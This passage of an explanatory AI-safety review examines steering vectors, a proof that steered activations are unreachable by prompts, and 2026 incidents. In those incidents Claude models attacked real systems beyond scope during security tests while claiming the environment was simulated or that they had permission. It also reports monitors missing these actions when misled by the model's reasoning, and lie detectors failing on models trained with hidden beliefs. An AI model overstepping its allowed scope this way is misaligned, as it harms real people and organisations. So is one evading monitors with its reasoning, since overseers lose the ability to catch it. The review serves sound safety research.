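The steered model still refuses the harmful request, so it passes a standard safety test. But steering has removed the margin that protected it against jailbreaks. The mechanism may be more complicated than this, since removing steering's overlap with the refusal direction did not solve the problem.

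Goyal and Daumé's other experiment bears more directly on false beliefs. They steered models to follow a document in the prompt when it contradicted what the models had learned. This worked, and the models could still answer from memory when there was no document, but steering also made irrelevant or misleading text influence them more. In the cake example, steering that gets a model to accept 350°F from a reliable cookbook might also get it to accept 450°F from a page about pizza. The vector makes the model rely more on its prompt in general, without helping it judge which pages are reliable.

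### States that no prompt can produce

Developers and outside testers usually examine a model by prompting it. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proved that steering almost surely puts a model into an internal state that no prompt could produce.

The proof relies on there being only a finite number of prompts up to a given length. Each prompt produces one activation at each layer and position, so the activations that prompts can reach are isolated points in a continuous space. For example, suppose an activation were a single number and the only three prompts produced 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. An intervention that added 0.1 would give 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0, and no prompt produces any of those values.

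A carefully chosen push could still land on one of the points, as 0.3 does when it moves 0.2 to 0.5. To show that this doesn't happen by accident, Mishra and colleagues considered the squared distance between a steered activation and the activation from another prompt:

$$g(\Theta) = \lVert r' - (r + \lambda v)\rVert^2.$$

Here $r'$ is the activation from the other prompt, $r$ is the activation before the push, $\lambda v$ is the push and $\Theta$ is the model's weights. For common types of transformer, $g$ is real-analytic, a kind of smooth function that is zero either everywhere or only on a set of measure zero. They showed that it isn't zero everywhere. A model whose training starts from random weights therefore has probability zero of producing an exact match. The argument also covers vectors computed as a difference of means, because those vectors are themselves smooth functions of the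 weights. Someone could design a vector to force a match at one token, but the activations would almost surely differ at the next.

Prompting an unsteered model cannot establish how it will behave once a developer adds steering, so the developer has to repeat the safety tests with the steering vector applied. If someone with access to the activations can steer a model into harmful behaviour, that doesn't prove a user could get the same behaviour with a prompt. Similarly, evaluators who steer a model to make it less aware of being tested may observe behaviour that would never occur in ordinary use.

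The theorem concerns exact internal states, however, and different states can produce the same answer. Two differently worded questions about oven temperature also almost surely produce different activations, yet the model may answer 350°F to both. Mishra and colleagues also searched for prompts that would reproduce steered activations in three models and found none that came close. But Bigelow and colleagues could predict a model's answers by adding the effects of steering and of examples in the prompt, which suggests that the two often lead to similar behaviour. The proof is therefore a good reason to test the steered model itself, though only weak evidence that its answers will differ from any a prompt could produce.

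### Did the models believe that they were in a simulation?

In the summer of 2026, several Claude models took harmful actions against real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it. In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents largely to the models' belief that everything they encountered was part of the exercise. In September, it published an assessment of four such incidents and withdrew that explanation because it was based on what the models said they believed.

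The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, the copies judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly recognised the evidence as real in about 1 per cent of its steps. It could evidently interpret the evidence correctly, but rarely did so during the task.

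Anthropic then reran the model from chosen points with altered evidence. From one of these points, the model said the target might be real in about 11 per cent of runs, and in about 88 per cent when the evidence included signs that it was real. Yet it continued with the actions in question about 45 per cent of the time in either case. When a line stated outright that the system was on the public internet, the model never continued by the original route, although in 22 per cent of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

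A reminder of which systems the task covered also worked, but its effect faded quickly. The model stopped in 90 per cent of runs when the reminder came last in its context, in 55 per cent when one turn of its own work followed, and in 40 per cent after three turns. Without a reminder it never stopped. This is an important weakness of correcting a model by prompt, because an agent may continue for thousands of steps after reading its instructions.

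The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, had a separate incident with the same model in July. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Unlike in the other tests, the model was deliberately given internet access. In August, the institute was still unsure how far the model had believed it was in a fictional scenario, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

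UK AISI later investigated how the model's failure to act as intended had contributed to the incident (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, 2026). For this investigation, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the original test in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often concluded, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, though the problem was especially prominent in Mythos 5.

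### A stuck belief or a gap between belief and action?

If Mythos 5 had an entrenched false belief that its surroundings were simulated, we would expect it to keep saying so when the evidence changed and when someone questioned it. It didn't do so consistently in either situation. Its statements shifted with the evidence, and it admitted possible harm about twice as often when told that its answer was a private note (27 per cent of the time, up from 13). When it conceded some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, in 56 per cent of cases it went back to being certain that everything was simulated, and in only 7 per cent it stopped or scaled back its actions.

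A gap between belief and action fits these results better. The model became much more likely to say that the target might be real, but its actions hardly changed. The effect of the reminder about scope also fits this reading. The reminder gave the model no new evidence about whether its surroundings were real, yet it stopped most runs while it was recent. Anthropic suspects that the model tended to continue a course of action just because it had already started it.

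Belief may still have played some part. The unambiguous statement did stop the original course of action, so perhaps the model held back only when it was nearly certain of causing harm. That would make the fault recklessness rather than a false belief, because a careful agent would stop long before it was certain. In the institute's replays, the model often reasoned, correctly, that its targets were simulated. But that belief doesn't easily explain why it also attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

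Anthropic also checked the model's activations for hidden doubts. In 44 of 234 steps where the model referred to a simulation, a tool that translates activations into sentences produced descriptions suggesting that the surroundings were real. Such tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic considers this evidence weak.

The behaviour of one of the other models, an internal research model that eventually recognised a real company and stopped, seems to have depended more on what it believed. When Anthropic reran it from that point, it backed off in 5.5 per cent of runs. Starting its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real raised this to 100 per cent, and a statement that it was simulated lowered it to zero. But words placed in a model's reasoning may directly determine its next action, as they did in Okcu and colleagues' maze.

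Claude Opus 4.7 already knew that its target was real, so steering it towards "this is real" would not have corrected a false belief. It usually said that it had permission. More evidence that the target was real made almost no difference, but a notice that access was not permitted reduced the share of runs in which it acted against the target from 69 to 23 per cent, and a firmer instruction stopped these actions.

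### Checking actions as well as beliefs

If changing what a model says about its situation doesn't reliably change what it does, safety measures also have to target its actions. Blocking an action at run time can work whatever the model believes. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors, which can halt a run, reliably catch the kind of behaviour seen in the incidents.

Other monitors did less well, partly because they read the model's reasoning. One monitor, designed to review transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's claims that everything was simulated led it to conclude that no harm was occurring. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent. Removing the reasoning had the opposite effect for the internal research model. The monitor caught the incident only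 because the model had described the harm in its reasoning, and it flagged nothing when the reasoning was removed. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning would therefore catch more than either alone.

Changing the weights also helped. Anthropic trained a version of Mythos 5 on more tasks that reward respecting boundaries, including impossible tasks where the right response is to give up. It averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model. In simulated security exercises, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1, both newer models. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important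 evidence of a failure even when the model states that it is in a simulation.

### Test models with unverified beliefs

Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute raised doubts about models trained to lie, and those doubts also affect claims that a correction worked. Most of these models were built from Llama 3.3 70B or from weaker models without reasoning training, and Llama 3.3 70B did poorly in their introspection tests. The models with hidden behaviours in the honesty-steering experiments were also versions of Llama 3.3 70B.

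If researchers don't check what a model believes, a bad honesty intervention can score higher than a good one. Suppose they train 100 models to say that the sky is green, after which 50 still believe it is blue and 50 believe it is green. They then score a steering vector by the share of models it makes say "blue". A vector that made every model honest would score 50 per cent, because the models that believe the sky is green would still say "green". A vector that only made models contradict their latest training would score 100 per cent, even though half of them would be saying something they didn't believe. The second vector might help an auditor look for hidden behaviour, but its score wouldn't be evidence that it makes models honest.

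Cooney and colleagues tested four lie detectors on 13 reasoning models they had trained to have hidden beliefs. They could verify these beliefs in the models' written reasoning, and the beliefs also affected the models' behaviour on new tasks. When models lied because a prompt told them to, all four detectors worked better on more capable models, across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. On the 13 trained models, every detector that relied on activations or output probabilities did much worse. A developer who uses such a detector to decide when to switch on steering could therefore miss lies that training has put into the weights.

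Only a detector that read the models' reasoning still performed well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82 (chance is 0.5). It did so partly because the researchers had selected models whose beliefs were visible in their reasoning. It would not work on a model whose reasoning is hidden, and it could mislead researchers about a model like Mythos 5, whose written reasoning described a simulation while its answers to direct questions sometimes did not.
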